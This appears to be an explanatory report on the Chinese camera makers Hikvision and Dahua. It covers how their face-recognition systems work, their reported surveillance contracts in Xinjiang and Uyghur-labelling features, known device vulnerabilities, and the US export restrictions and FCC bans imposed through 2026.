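# Hikvision and Dahua: Surveillance Technology, Xinjiang and Government Restrictions

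## The two companies and how their camera systems work

Hikvision and Dahua are Chinese makers of video surveillance equipment. Both started in 2001 in Hangzhou, a city near Shanghai, and by 2024 they together held about 40% of the world market for surveillance cameras. They sell cameras, recorders that store the footage and artificial intelligence (AI) software that analyses it. Since the late 2010s, the United States and other governments have restricted both companies over human rights and national security. The human rights concern is the companies' reported part in the surveillance of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, in the Xinjiang region of western China. The security concern is that a foreign state could use cameras in government buildings or power stations to spy, or to break into the networks behind them. What the software can recognise matters mainly for the human rights concern,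 while how well the devices resist intruders and who controls the companies matter for the security concern.

### Origins, sales and owners

Hikvision is the larger company. When it was founded in 2001, Zhejiang HIK Information Technology took 51% and the investor Gong Hongjia took 49%. It listed on the Shenzhen Stock Exchange in 2010. Hikvision (2026) reported 2025 revenue of RMB 92.51 billion (about $12.95 billion), almost unchanged from 2024, and a net profit of RMB 14.20 billion, up 18.5%. Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 rose 11.8% from a year earlier. Hikvision's main business brought in RMB 27.22 billion abroad in 2025, or 29.4% of total revenue. The full foreign share is somewhat higher because that figure excludes the newer subsidiaries, which sell products such as home cameras, robots, thermal imagers and car electronics and bring in more than a quarter of revenue.

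Fu Liquan, a former defence industry technician, founded Dahua with colleagues from a state-owned electronics factory. They began with digital video recorders and took the company public in Shenzhen in 2008. Dahua has about a third of Hikvision's revenue but depends far more on foreign customers. According to a Chinese broker's note on its results, *2025 年年报业绩稳健亮眼，AI 收入目标彰显产业信心* (2026), Dahua's revenue in 2025 was RMB 32.74 billion, of which RMB 15.99 billion, or 48.8%, came from abroad. Its gross margin abroad was 46.5%, against 40.6% overall, so losing a foreign market would probably reduce its profits proportionally more than its sales. Chinese government customers accounted for RMB 4.12 billion, about an eighth of revenue. According to the summary of Dahua's annual report, *2025 年年度报告摘要* (2026), it has 75 overseas subsidiaries and branches and does business in more than 180 countries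 and regions.

The two companies differ most in who owns them. According to Hikvision's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the state-owned CETHIK Group held 37.28% of its shares at the end of 2025. Two other bodies under the same parent, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), held 2.71% and 1.97%. The three act in concert and together control about 42%. Hikvision names CETC, a state defence-electronics group, as its "actual controller", the term in Chinese company filings for whoever ultimately directs a listed company. The largest private stake is Gong Hongjia's 10.50%. State ownership was once a sensitive subject for Hikvision. In 2015 IPVM, a US trade publication and research group on video surveillance, criticised the company for obscuring its government ownership, and the president of Hikvision's North American arm accused the site of seeking financial gain.

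Dahua's main owner is its founder, Fu, who held 34.18% at the end of 2020. His wife, Chen Ailing, held 2.38%. State investors are minority shareholders. The telecoms group China Mobile bought $740 million of new shares in 2023, which gave it 8.8%, and two state financial firms brought the state's total to 11.67%. According to Dahua's *2025 Semi-Annual Report* (2025), Fu is also the company's legal representative, the person who acts for it in law. He chairs the company and leads its Communist Party committee, so Dahua is fairly close to the party despite being privately owned. Still, arguments against Hikvision based on state control do not fully apply to Dahua.

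### From the lens to an alert

In a camera above a station entrance, a sensor turns light into an image, and a processor compresses the video and sends it over a network to a recorder or server. Software then performs face detection, which finds whether and where a face appears in a frame but does not identify the person. A typical system keeps the sharpest view of each face, rotates and scales it so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions, and passes the result to a neural network.

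The network converts the face into a template, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Engineers train it on many photographs of the same people, adjusting it until pictures of one person produce similar templates and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The system compares whole templates, so individual numbers need not correspond to features such as nose length or eye colour. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between templates *a* and *b*, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|). It equals 1 when the two point in the same direction and is near 0 for most pairs of strangers.

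A watchlist is a stored set of face templates with names attached. The computer compares the template of each passer-by's face with every entry and raises an alert if a similarity score exceeds a threshold. An operator then sees the two faces side by side, with the time and place, and decides what to do. People choose the threshold, and a higher one flags fewer strangers but misses more of the people on the list.

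The camera systems also use attribute recognition, which labels people by traits such as age, sex, clothing and, in some systems, presumed ethnicity. Ethnicity labels are central to the evidence on Xinjiang. Attribute recognition does not require a watchlist, so police can search for a man in a red jacket without knowing who he is. Because the system stores the labels in a database with the images, they can search past footage as well.

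The computing can take place in the camera, in a recorder on site or in a distant data centre. Dahua uses all three and has been moving more of the work towards the camera. Its engineers train small models to imitate large ones, store their parameters at lower precision and remove parts that contribute little, so that the models run on cameras with very basic chips. Being able to use cheap chips matters more to a company that has lost access to many US chips. A camera that does its own analysis can send a cropped face and a few labels instead of a full video stream, which makes it much cheaper to run recognition across a whole city.

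### Why accurate systems still flag the wrong people

Here is an invented example. Suppose 20,000 people a day pass the station camera, the watchlist holds 5,000 names, and the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 10 million comparisons. That sounds like a superb error rate. But each passer-by goes up against every name:

20,000 × 5,000 = 100 million comparisons a day

100 million ÷ 10 million = 10 false alerts a day

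Each passer-by has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being wrongly flagged. But if three people on the list walk past that day and the system catches all three, 10 of the operator's 13 alerts will point at the wrong person. A hundred such entrances would produce about 1,000 false alerts a day, and doubling the watchlist would double that number. The police could tighten the threshold until the error rate fell to one in 100 million, which would leave one false alert a day at the station, but they would then miss more of the people they were looking for, especially those in bad light or with their faces turned away.

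Errors are also more likely for some people than for others, which the sum doesn't account for. Relatives resemble one another, and software trained mostly on one population tends to make more mistakes with others. The harm from a false alert depends on the response. A second look from a careful operator does the passer-by no harm, but if police detain people on the strength of the alert alone, the same ten errors result in ten wrongful detentions.

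### Searching footage with words

With attribute labels, an officer can search only for traits that engineers chose in advance. Newer systems remove much of that limit by combining image analysis with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. One common method trains a model on images paired with descriptions until a picture and a matching sentence produce similar lists of numbers. Search then works much as face matching does, but with a typed sentence instead of a photograph.

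Dahua introduced its Xinghan family of large models in 2023 and now has separate series for vision, language and the two combined. Its public security customers can search images, video or behaviour by typing a description. The same product line raises alerts for 12 kinds of "abnormal" behaviour, including fighting, carrying a weapon and unfurling a banner. Dahua reports a gain in accuracy of more than 20% over its older, smaller models. Unfurling a banner endangers nobody, and the obvious reason for police to want an alert about it is to detect protests. IPVM reported in May 2023 that Dahua technology detected protest signs and passed the faces of protesters to Chinese police.

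Traffic police can write new alerts in plain language, such as one for a pickup truck with people riding in the back. Dahua reports an accuracy above 95% for such requests, but the number of false alarms also depends on how many vehicles go by.

Hikvision has also built its own large models, called Guanlan, and in 2025 it launched hundreds of products based on them for cameras, back-end equipment and cloud centres. Its text search lets an operator retrieve footage by typing a prompt, and the *Financial Times* has reported that local governments across China are adding such tools to their existing surveillance systems. This matters because cities have recorded far more video than anyone could watch, which protected most of the people in it. Text search removes much of that protection without any new cameras.

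### The camera as a way into a network

A network camera is a small computer with a lens and often a microphone. It runs an operating system, has a login page and may stay in use for ten years, but few owners update its software as they would a laptop's. An intruder who takes over a camera can watch and sometimes listen through it, use it to attack other machines on the same network, or add it to a botnet, a group of hijacked devices controlled by one attacker.

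In September 2016, a botnet flooded the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with traffic in the largest attack of its type up to then. The internet provider Level 3 Communications found that Dahua cameras and recorders, including units sold under other brands, were the most common devices in the botnet. Malware had infected nearly a million Dahua devices. The attack was criminal, and nothing about it suggests that the Chinese state was involved. It shows how much damage one weakness can do when a manufacturer ships the same software on a very large number of devices.

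Serious flaws in both companies' products became public in 2017. In March researchers found that outsiders could remotely download the list of usernames and scrambled passwords from many Dahua cameras and recorders, and use it to get in. In May a US government advisory described a flaw in seven series of Hikvision cameras that let an attacker pass as a legitimate user and obtain sensitive data. In September 2021 Hikvision announced a command-injection flaw, CVE-2021-36260. A device with this type of flaw can mistake outside input for instructions to its operating system, which can give an attacker full control. Hikvision issued corrected software. The same month Dahua acknowledged that attackers could bypass the login check on more than 30 of its models.

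None of this proves that anyone put the flaws there on purpose. Programmers make such mistakes at every company that sells connected devices, and a planted weakness can look exactly like an accidental one. The closest thing to evidence of intent in this record concerns Dahua in 2017. The researchers, who worked for a large American company, reported that someone had used the flaw on cameras inside its network and that data had gone out through the firewall to China. After Dahua issued an update for 11 products, the researchers found the same weakness moved to a different part of the code and called this deliberate deception. If they were right, the move is hard to explain as carelessness. But a hasty repair can also leave a flaw in a new place, and a connection to an address in China does not establish who received the data.

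In 2021, the Italian public broadcaster RAI reported that Hikvision cameras connected to addresses registered in China as soon as they went online. Cameras that owners can watch from a phone routinely contact their maker's servers, so the connections alone show little without evidence of what data they carried. Hikvision declined to comment.

The companies have mostly responded to security flaws by fixing them. When IPVM broke into a Dahua camera for a BBC *Panorama* programme in 2023 and listened to the room through it, Dahua fixed the flaw after learning of it. Hikvision hired FTI Consulting to audit the security of its products, *Axios* reported in 2022. Patches and audits deal reasonably well with accidental flaws if owners install the updates. They do less for a buyer who distrusts the manufacturer, because an audit covers only the version tested and the manufacturer writes the next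 one. Hikvision's ownership matters to security for this reason, since a state group controls the company that writes the updates, whether or not it has ever misused them. Hikvision's annual report warns shareholders that the company cannot "completely eliminate" the risk of attacks and data breaches, which is true of any maker of connected cameras.

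## Reported work in Xinjiang and the 2019 US export restrictions

The human rights case against Hikvision and Dahua comes mainly from their work in Xinjiang. In the late 2010s the Chinese authorities detained up to a million people there, mostly Uyghurs, in what they called re-education camps, and filled the region's towns with cameras, checkpoints and small police stations. Former detainees have described torture, rape and forced labour. Beijing rejects the accusations of abuse, and Chinese state media have defended the surveillance as "necessary to counter terrorism". In 2022, according to IPVM, the UN human rights office found the surveillance "highly invasive" and "likely to be discriminatory".

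Critics accuse Hikvision and Dahua of selling equipment to the Xinjiang authorities, running the systems afterwards, and knowing what the police did with them. The sales are well documented, and there is good evidence that Hikvision maintained its systems after building them. Claims about what either company knew rest mostly on inference.

### The contracts

In 2017 Hikvision won five contracts with local governments, one in the regional capital, Urumqi, and four in rural counties in the south. In the May 2022 IPVM white paper *Hikvision, Xinjiang, Uyghurs & Human Rights Abuses*, Healy put their combined value at about $275 million, although the figures for the separate projects add up to $285 million.

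| Place | Value | What the project included | Operating term ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urumqi High-tech Zone | $73 million | About 30,000 cameras, a video analysis hub, police checkpoints, drones | 2028 |
| Yutian County | $58 million | A "safe city" policing system, mosque cameras | 2034 |
| Lop County | $55 million | A regional camera network, a video analysis centre | Not stated |
| Pishan County | $53 million | Regional facial recognition, mosque cameras, a camp's surveillance system | 2040 |
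| Moyu County | $46 million | About 35,000 cameras, systems at all 967 mosques, a camp's surveillance system | 2035 |

Cameras at the mosques recorded who attended, which put worshippers at risk because going to a mosque in the region could get a person marked as a potential terrorist. Video links also let officials broadcast sermons they had approved in advance. Healy names Yutian as a third county where Hikvision agreed to equip a camp, though his summary of the Yutian project does not mention a camp.

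Under this kind of contract, a company designs, builds and finances a system, operates it for some years and then hands it to the government. Hikvision's *关于终止五个 PPP 项目合同的公告* (2024), its notice on ending the five contracts, describes a narrower role for the company, with a year of construction followed by 10 to 20 years of maintenance. Five project companies, which Hikvision set up jointly with local government investment firms, handled the work. Maintenance could mean repairing cameras and updating software without anyone at Hikvision watching the footage. Even so, a company that maintains cameras at a mosque for years almost certainly knows where they are. The contracts do not show that Hikvision's staff picked out people for the police to detain.

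Dahua's projects were bigger. IPVM's *Evidence of Dahua's Involvement In Xinjiang Surveillance*, which predates the US restrictions, counted five, worth nearly $1 billion in total. The largest, in Yarkant, a county of around 850,000 people, was worth $686 million, or about $800 per resident. Dahua agreed to spend a year building a video network, police stations and rural security posts, and then nine years operating them. But during a national crackdown on local government debt, Dahua reported that work had stopped with the project half built, so it had delivered much less than it agreed to. By contrast, Hikvision's notice confirms that construction of its own five projects finished in 2018.

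In Qiemo County, Dahua and a local firm, Leon Technology, won a $61 million contract for police stations, data centres and checkpoints. The tender also required mobile devices that record the identifying addresses of nearby phones. Police could combine these records with camera footage to link a phone to a face, then use the phone to track someone the cameras had failed to recognise.

IPVM found no evidence that Dahua directly supplied the camps or that it supplied the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system that combines data from cameras, phones and checkpoints and flags people for detention. Hikvision's state parent, CETC, built the platform, and Human Rights Watch reported that Hikvision won a contract for part of the work. *Dahua’s Links to Human Rights Abuses in East Turkistan*, by the Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group, accuses police across the region of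 using Dahua cameras to target Uyghurs for arrest. This is compatible with IPVM's finding, because police can use street cameras to make arrests.

Hikvision probably had a larger presence in Xinjiang than its five contracts suggest. In a tender from the Aksu area, officials wrote that "most of" Xinjiang's county and city command centres for "stability maintenance" used Hikvision's platform. They had a reason to exaggerate, because they were justifying a purchase from Hikvision without competing bids. But they are unlikely to have invented the claim, since other officials could easily have checked it.

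Hikvision also seems to have had research staff in Urumqi. Between 2017 and 2019, recruiters advertised jobs at a "Hikvision Xinjiang Research Institute" on a base of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. Many of the advertisements were open only to Han Chinese. Hikvision told IPVM that it had no such institute and had not approved advertisements placed by an outside agency. It added that its own Urumqi advertisements were for work with commercial customers. However, a map on its website had shown a research centre in Xinjiang, which Hikvision removed after IPVM asked about it.

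### Inside the camps

Photographs and film can be used to check the contracts. IPVM identified a Hikvision camera in a 2019 BBC report on a camp. In 2021 a travel blogger filmed sites that *BuzzFeed News* had identified from satellite images as camps, and IPVM recognised Hikvision models on guard towers in Mori County and at a prison in Urumqi. At a detention centre in Jimsar County, IPVM could make out only a casing typical of Hikvision, which is weaker evidence. Such images show that a camp had Hikvision cameras, but the police could have bought them from a dealer without the company's knowledge.

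Ovalbek Turdakun, a former detainee now in the United States, has said that he and 22 cellmates were under constant surveillance by Hikvision cameras with a speaker attached. He said guards used the speaker to stop them talking, and the men had to ask through the camera for permission to use the toilet. A book on the camps similarly reports that cameras let one to three guards manage a whole floor. If that is right, the cameras made it possible to hold far more people than the available guards could otherwise have controlled.

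In May 2022 the researcher Adrian Zenz and a group of news organisations published the Xinjiang Police Files, documents that a hacker had taken from police computers in two counties. They include more than 2,800 photographs of detainees, internal speeches and instructions for guards. The files are strong evidence of how police ran the camps, including details that suppliers' contracts would not record. They are evidence against Hikvision or Dahua only where a document identifies the company's equipment or staff.

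### Software that labels people as Uyghur

Healy (2021) testified to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial panel in London, that in addition to building face recognition, developers who want to label people as Uyghur need a separate collection of thousands of Uyghur faces, which people have to sort by hand. He estimated that this probably takes thousands of hours. A company is therefore unlikely to build a working Uyghur detector by accident.

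At a conference in 2018, Hikvision showed software for detecting an "ethnic minority". In 2019 it told *The New York Times* that it had begun phasing out such features the year before. But that November, IPVM found a page on Hikvision's Chinese website for a camera that could supposedly tell Uyghurs from Han with at least 90% accuracy. The page had been up for seven months, and IPVM reported that Hikvision deleted it soon after IPVM asked about it. Another Hikvision product page, first posted in 2020, described a server that recorded whether a person belonged to a minority as "unknown, yes, no".

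Hikvision also helped write at least three Chinese technical standards for police and security cameras that include ethnicity among the data to record. Healy argues that "ethnicity" in these standards means Uyghur, and tenders from several provinces ask for software that separates Uyghurs from Han. The standards are weaker evidence than the camera page, because Chinese identity cards state the holder's ethnicity and police could fill in the field without using software to guess it from a face.

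In November 2020, the engineer Serge Bazanski found a setting for Uyghurs in software that Dahua had posted publicly for developers. Uyghurs were the only ethnicity the code mentioned by name, the South China Morning Post reported. Dahua removed the code shortly after Bazanski tweeted about it, and said that it "does not sell products that feature [an] ethnicity-focused recognition function".

The Los Angeles Times' *Major camera company can sort people by race* (2021) soon cast doubt on that denial. It described support documents for Dahua's police platform that offered a "real-time warning for Uighurs" and another for "non-local Uighurs". A guide to a different police product listed "Uighurs with hidden terrorist inclinations" among the groups it could track. The newspaper could not establish whether any police force had used these features, and Dahua did not answer its questions. In a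 later statement, Dahua described training and internal controls meant to keep its technology from being used to discriminate by ethnicity, and said its understanding of the ethical issues had "evolved over time".

A manual or a line of code can show that a company designed a feature, and perhaps that it was ready to sell it, but not that an officer in Xinjiang received an alert and acted on it. Still, the Dahua documents were for police customers and used the word "warning", so it is hard to think of a harmless purpose for them.

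### What Hikvision says it knew

Hikvision usually replies that it sells equipment and does not control how buyers use it. In 2019 it told Reuters that it did not know where or how customers were using its products. In 2021 it gave a similar answer to Fraser Sampson, then the UK's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, and added that it had no access to devices without the user's permission. Sampson pointed out that the Xinjiang projects were "very clearly a joint enterprise arrangement" meant to last two decades. Hikvision would not tell him whether abuses were taking place in Xinjiang and offered a private meeting instead.

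Hikvision's defence is reasonable for cameras sold through dealers but weak for the five projects, because the buyers specified mosques and camps in the documents and Hikvision agreed to maintain the systems for years. The ethics council of Norway's sovereign wealth fund relied on those long maintenance terms when it recommended selling the fund's Hikvision shares. Hikvision told the council that it was a misunderstanding to think the company had known what went on in the camps.

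In 2019 Hikvision hired Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, to review its conduct in Xinjiang. He concluded that it had not entered the five projects intending to take part in abuses, had not knowingly committed abuses itself, and had not acted in "willful disregard". Hikvision has often quoted this conclusion, but it had published nothing else from the report by the time of Healy's 2022 paper. Outsiders therefore could not see which documents Prosper had read, whom he had interviewed or how he had reached his view. His conclusion is also about what the company intended, so it does not rule out that police used its cameras to detain innocent people.

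### What ended in 2024

On 13 December 2024 Hikvision announced that it had ended all five contracts, Reuters (2024) reported. According to its notice, the local governments had agreed to the terminations under the terms of the contracts, and the project companies would settle their remaining debts and do no other business. Later that month Dahua announced its exit from five government projects in Xinjiang, which it had won in 2016 and 2017. According to Turkistan Times' *China’s Dahua Technology Ends Xinjiang Projects*, it had already ended some of them early, and others were still operating. Neither company explained its decision. Biometric Update's *Hikvision cancels 5 biometric surveillance contracts in Xinjiang* suggested that Hikvision expected more pressure from the incoming Trump administration.

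Hikvision had finished building its systems six years earlier, so it gave up only their maintenance, which did not in itself remove the cameras. It is unclear who maintains the systems now, or whether either company still sells equipment in Xinjiang through dealers or ordinary purchases. The withdrawals ended the long-term role that made Hikvision's claim of ignorance so hard to believe, but they probably changed much less for people living under surveillance.

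### How the Entity List works

Five years before the withdrawals, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added 28 Chinese organisations to the US Commerce Department's Entity List, effective 9 October 2019. Nobody may send goods, software or technology covered by US export rules to organisations on this list without a licence. Twenty of the 28 were Xinjiang public bodies: the regional police authority, 18 police bureaus under it and a police college. The other eight were companies, including Hikvision, Dahua and the AI firms SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek.

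The US government based the restrictions on the repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. It accused the police of "engaging in" conduct contrary to US foreign policy interests and the companies of "enabling" it. It did not cite insecure cameras or spying on Americans.

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. To add an organisation, it needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the organisation has been involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. This is a far lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require. The government does not have to consult the public first. The 2019 notice gave one general statement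 of reasons for all 28 organisations and did not set out the evidence against any of them. Dahua called its listing baseless, and Hikvision has described the US sanctions as politically motivated.

Adding an organisation to the Entity List takes a majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can block a removal. Neither Hikvision nor Dahua appears to have been removed.

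The licence requirement covers every item subject to US export rules, even ordinary goods. Most items face a presumption of denial, meaning that officials will refuse a licence unless the applicant shows good reason to grant it. Officials consider a few categories case by case, including some consumer and medical goods that protect against chemical or biological agents. The requirement also covers re-exports, so a distributor in Singapore needs a licence to send American-made chips to Hikvision in Hangzhou.

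The 2019 export restrictions limit what Hikvision and Dahua can obtain, but do not ban their cameras. Dahua could still sell to American customers after October 2019, and in 2020 it reportedly sold Amazon 1,500 thermal cameras for about $10 million. The US restrictions on buying and importing the equipment come from separate laws based on national security.

In March 2023 the Commerce Department added 11 more organisations from four countries to the Entity List. Five were Xinjiang companies, according to the Federal Register's *Additions to the Entity List* (2023). The notice did not mention Hikvision, but the five are the project companies Hikvision named in its 2024 filing. The Urumqi company's office was in a building that the 2019 rule had listed as a Hikvision address. This time the presumption of denial applied to all items. The department also wrote into its regulations that protecting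 human rights anywhere in the world is a valid reason for a listing. A US appeals court had accepted that reasoning in 2022, in a case brought by a Xinjiang textile company.

The department had to name the subsidiaries because a listing does not automatically extend to companies that the listed firm owns. In September 2025 it issued a rule to cover affiliates in which listed parties own 50% or more, but it suspended the rule that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027. Until then, a Hikvision subsidiary that is not on the list can still buy many US goods, provided it does not pass them to a listed company. The department has also listed companies at risk of diverting goods to Hikvision, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

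### The effect on sales and supplies

Both companies have grown since the listing, so if its aim was to shrink them, it has failed. Hikvision's revenue rose about 85%, from about RMB 50 billion in 2018, the last full year before the listing, to RMB 92.5 billion in 2025. Dahua's grew more slowly, from about RMB 24 billion to RMB 32.7 billion. Hikvision's *2026年三季度报告* (2026) shows revenue of RMB 74.0 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up 12.6% on a year earlier, and Dahua's *2026 Third Quarter Report* (2026) shows RMB 25.1 billion, up 9.6%.

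These figures are weak evidence of whether the restrictions hurt the companies. Both might have grown faster without the restrictions, and revenue also depends on Chinese government budgets, the wider economy and purchasing bans abroad. The 15.1% fall in Hikvision's profit in 2024, for example, came five years after the listing and could easily have had other causes.

Chip supplies would be a better test, since they are what an export restriction can cut off, but there seem to be no public figures for how many US chips either company bought before and after 2019. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* reported that products with Nvidia chips were still on sale nearly three years or more after the listing. This does not prove that anyone broke the rules, because Hikvision could have bought the chips before October 2019, and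 US export rules do not cover every chip that an American company designs and has made abroad.

Both companies have had time to adapt by stockpiling, finding Chinese suppliers and designing software for simpler chips. In the first nine months of 2026, Hikvision's cash flow from operations fell by 47%, which it attributed mainly to building up inventory. Concern about supplies could explain the buildup, but so could an expectation of higher sales or prices. The listing has probably made components more expensive and engineering harder for both companies, though how much is unknown. It came too late to affect the construction of Hikvision's five Xinjiang systems, which were already working when the rule took effect.

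## US bans on buying, importing and selling their equipment

Unlike the 2019 export restrictions, the US bans on Hikvision and Dahua equipment are based on national security concerns. Congress first barred the federal government from buying the cameras. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then blocked new models, then some sales of older ones, and finally parts inside other companies' products. Most of these bans apply only to certain uses, but a long dispute over one definition has helped keep all of the two companies' new models off the US market since 2022.

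### Section 889 and the investment ban

Section 889 of the US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019 names Hikvision and Dahua along with three other Chinese companies, the telecoms manufacturers Huawei and ZTE and the radio maker Hytera. Since August 2019 it has barred federal agencies from buying the equipment it covers. Since August 2020 it has also barred agencies from contracting with companies that use such equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system, even one unrelated to the contract. Federal grants and loans cannot pay for the equipment either.

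The law covers Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera equipment only when its purpose is public safety, the security of government facilities, physical surveillance of critical infrastructure or other national security work. Most of the later disputes are about these uses. A camera above a bakery till is normally not covered. A large federal contractor still has good reason to remove all its Hikvision cameras, because replacing them probably costs less than losing a contract in a dispute over their purpose.

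Other measures concern investors and military contracts. In 2020, the Defense Department put Hikvision on a list of companies linked to China's military, and in 2022 it added Dahua to a successor list. A presidential order of November 2020 barred Americans from investing in the companies then listed. President Biden replaced it in June 2021 with an order that kept the ban on buying Hikvision shares and added human rights to the security grounds for it, citing the use of Chinese surveillance technology for repression.

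### From a list to a ban on new models

The FCC regulates cameras because almost all electronic devices emit some radio energy, even if only as a by-product. Most models therefore need FCC approval, called equipment authorization, before anyone may import or market them in the United States. On 12 March 2021 the FCC put Hikvision and Dahua equipment on its Covered List of products that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. It relied on Congress's judgment in Section 889 and copied the covered uses from that law.

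At first, the listing barred companies from spending FCC-administered subsidies on the equipment, but they could still use other money to import and sell it, according to the FCC's *Brief for Respondents* (2026). In November 2021 Congress passed the Secure Equipment Act, which gave the FCC a year to stop authorizing equipment on the list. The FCC adopted the necessary rules in November 2022.

In principle, the 2022 rules left Hikvision and Dahua a way to sell new cameras to shops and homes. Each company first had to submit a compliance plan explaining how it would keep its equipment away from covered uses, and the full FCC had to approve the plan. The trade magazine SDM reported at the time that the FCC had frozen all their applications until they completed these plans.

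Hikvision and Dahua challenged the rules in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April 2024 the court upheld the ban, finding that the Secure Equipment Act removed "any doubt" about the FCC's power to impose it. But it rejected the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure", which covered anything "connected to" 16 broad sectors of the economy. The judges found it "entirely implausible" that every system connected to food and agriculture, for example, was critical to national security. They told the FCC to write a narrower definition and justify it.

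Hikvision filed a compliance plan later that month, with its own list of ten kinds of critical system. The FCC did not approve it, reasoning that it had to define critical infrastructure before it could judge whether a company would avoid selling to it. The agency did not propose a new definition until October 2025, and by June 2026 it had not approved any company's plan. Hikvision and Dahua had lost their main argument in court, and their win on the smaller one had delayed approval of a compliance plan, their only way back into the market. As a result, a law that restricts certain uses had worked as a complete ban on new models for more than three and a half years.

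### The ban on older models

Until late 2025, dealers could keep importing and selling any Hikvision or Dahua model that the FCC had authorized before the 2022 rules. Since December 2025, the FCC's *Second Report and Order and Second Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) has allowed FCC staff to stop the import and marketing of an older model without cancelling its authorization. Cancellation could make it illegal for owners to keep using a camera they had bought lawfully.

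Before using the power, staff must publish a notice identifying the equipment, take public comments for at least 30 days and weigh the security risk against the economic costs. The commissioners told staff to give "particular weight" to the finding that put the equipment on the Covered List, which made a ban likely, but not certain, for any listed product.

FCC staff proposed the first such ban on 27 March 2026. In a letter to its partners, Hikvision (2026) strongly opposed it but assured them that customers could keep using cameras they already had. The staff adopted the ban on 26 June in the FCC's *Prohibit the Importation and Marketing of Previously Authorized Covered Communications Equipment* (2026). It took effect on 16 July, according to *FCC issues ban to clean up historically authorized products*, an article from CAICT, a Chinese government research institute.

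The final order was narrower than many installers had feared. The staff agreed with Hikvision that any ban should apply only to the covered uses, so dealers may still import and sell the older models for other purposes. The staff also suspended the ban for critical infrastructure because they still had no valid definition of that term.

Installers and distributors told the FCC what they stood to lose:

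| Business or commenter | Hikvision stock | Hikvision's share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Russell Electric & Security Services | $28,000 | 100% |
| All Around Distributors | $200,000 | 20% |
| Tony Loun | $500,000 | 30% |

Another 22 commenters used the same template to make similar arguments. The FCC accepted that some businesses would lose sales but ruled that this did not outweigh the security risk. It also agreed with CTIA, a wireless industry group, that buyers had alternatives and that the companies had been on the list for years. The FCC refused a longer transition because importers might use the time to flood the market. It also refused Hytera's request to exempt spare parts and replacements, so a police department can't buy a new Hikvision camera to replace a broken one.

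The losses are real but probably smaller than reported, because the businesses gave their figures before they knew that other sales could continue. Installers who work mainly for shops can still sell existing stock, but those who work mainly for town halls and police departments have little use for it.

The FCC's order contains less evidence of a security risk than its wording suggests. The FCC relied on Congress's finding about the companies and gave no test results for any Hikvision or Dahua camera, so the order offers little to someone who doubts that finding. The agency noted that no commenter had disputed the security concerns, and it agreed with the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, that the older models are often "functionally identical" to the banned new ones. That similarity is a good reason to restrict the older models too if the new ones are dangerous.

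### A new definition and a ban on parts

The FCC adopted a new definition of critical infrastructure on 22 July 2026 in its *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). The term now means systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would seriously damage security, the economy, or public health or safety. The FCC's guidance still refers to the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, but a system connected to one of them no longer qualifies unless it also helps provide one of 55 national functions identified by the Department of Homeland Security.

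Hikvision objected that there was "little or no practical difference" between the new definition and the one the court had rejected. The objection is partly fair, because the sectors still include commercial facilities, food and healthcare, and a camera dealer can't easily tell which warehouse is vital to the country. But the requirement that a system be vital should exclude an ordinary restaurant that the old wording arguably covered. The FCC turned down Hikvision's ten-item list because it left out systems in communications, emergency services, healthcare and other sectors.

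The same order bans new authorizations for devices containing "logic-bearing hardware" from companies on the Covered List. The term roughly means digital electronics that run on timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses a second. It includes nearly any modern chip, and any circuit board with such a chip on it, but not a plastic housing, a simple resistor or a bare motor. The FCC left out software and firmware for now.

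A manufacturer could hide malicious functions in a chip, where antivirus programs would not normally find them and an update might not remove them. The FCC used this risk to justify the ban, though its examples do not show that Hikvision or Dahua has done this. CTIA complained that the term for the parts covered was too vague and that many such parts have nothing to do with users' data. Hikvision argued that manufacturers could not realistically trace every part. The FCC replied that they need to trace only parts from listed companies, and that many already keep inventories of their components. However, there is no central list of all the subsidiaries whose parts trigger the ban, according to *Covered List Roundup*, an October 2026 note by the law firm Wiley.

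The parts ban took effect on 13 October 2026. Smalley (2026) reported in *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* that the FCC first used the ban nine days later, against a wireless video transmitter and a dashboard camera. Both contained chips from the Huawei subsidiary HiSilicon, so the FCC did not apply the ban to a Hikvision or Dahua part in either case.

The new definition almost certainly took effect on the same day, because the FCC's *Erratum* (2026) gives the July rule changes one effective date, apart from later deadlines for online marketplaces. Under the June order, the suspension for critical infrastructure ended as soon as a definition was in force. The FCC can now also consider compliance plans, although Hikvision would probably have to rewrite the plan that uses its rejected list.

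The July order also requires Hikvision and Dahua to seek a new authorization for any change to their equipment. If the FCC applies this to software, it could delay security fixes for cameras that people already own. The agency has proposed exempting updates that reduce harm to consumers without adding new capabilities, but had not adopted the exemption when it published the correction in August.

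### One camera, three buyers

Suppose the FCC authorized a Hikvision camera in 2021, and a dealer now offers it to a clothes shop, a town police station and a privately owned power station. The table compares that camera with a new Hikvision model and with another brand's camera that contains a Hikvision circuit board.

| Camera | Shop | Police station | Power station |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 Hikvision model, offered in August 2026 | Allowed | Banned | Allowed during the suspension |
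| 2021 Hikvision model, offered in November 2026 | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| New Hikvision model without authorization | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Another brand's camera with a Hikvision board, authorized before 13 October 2026 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
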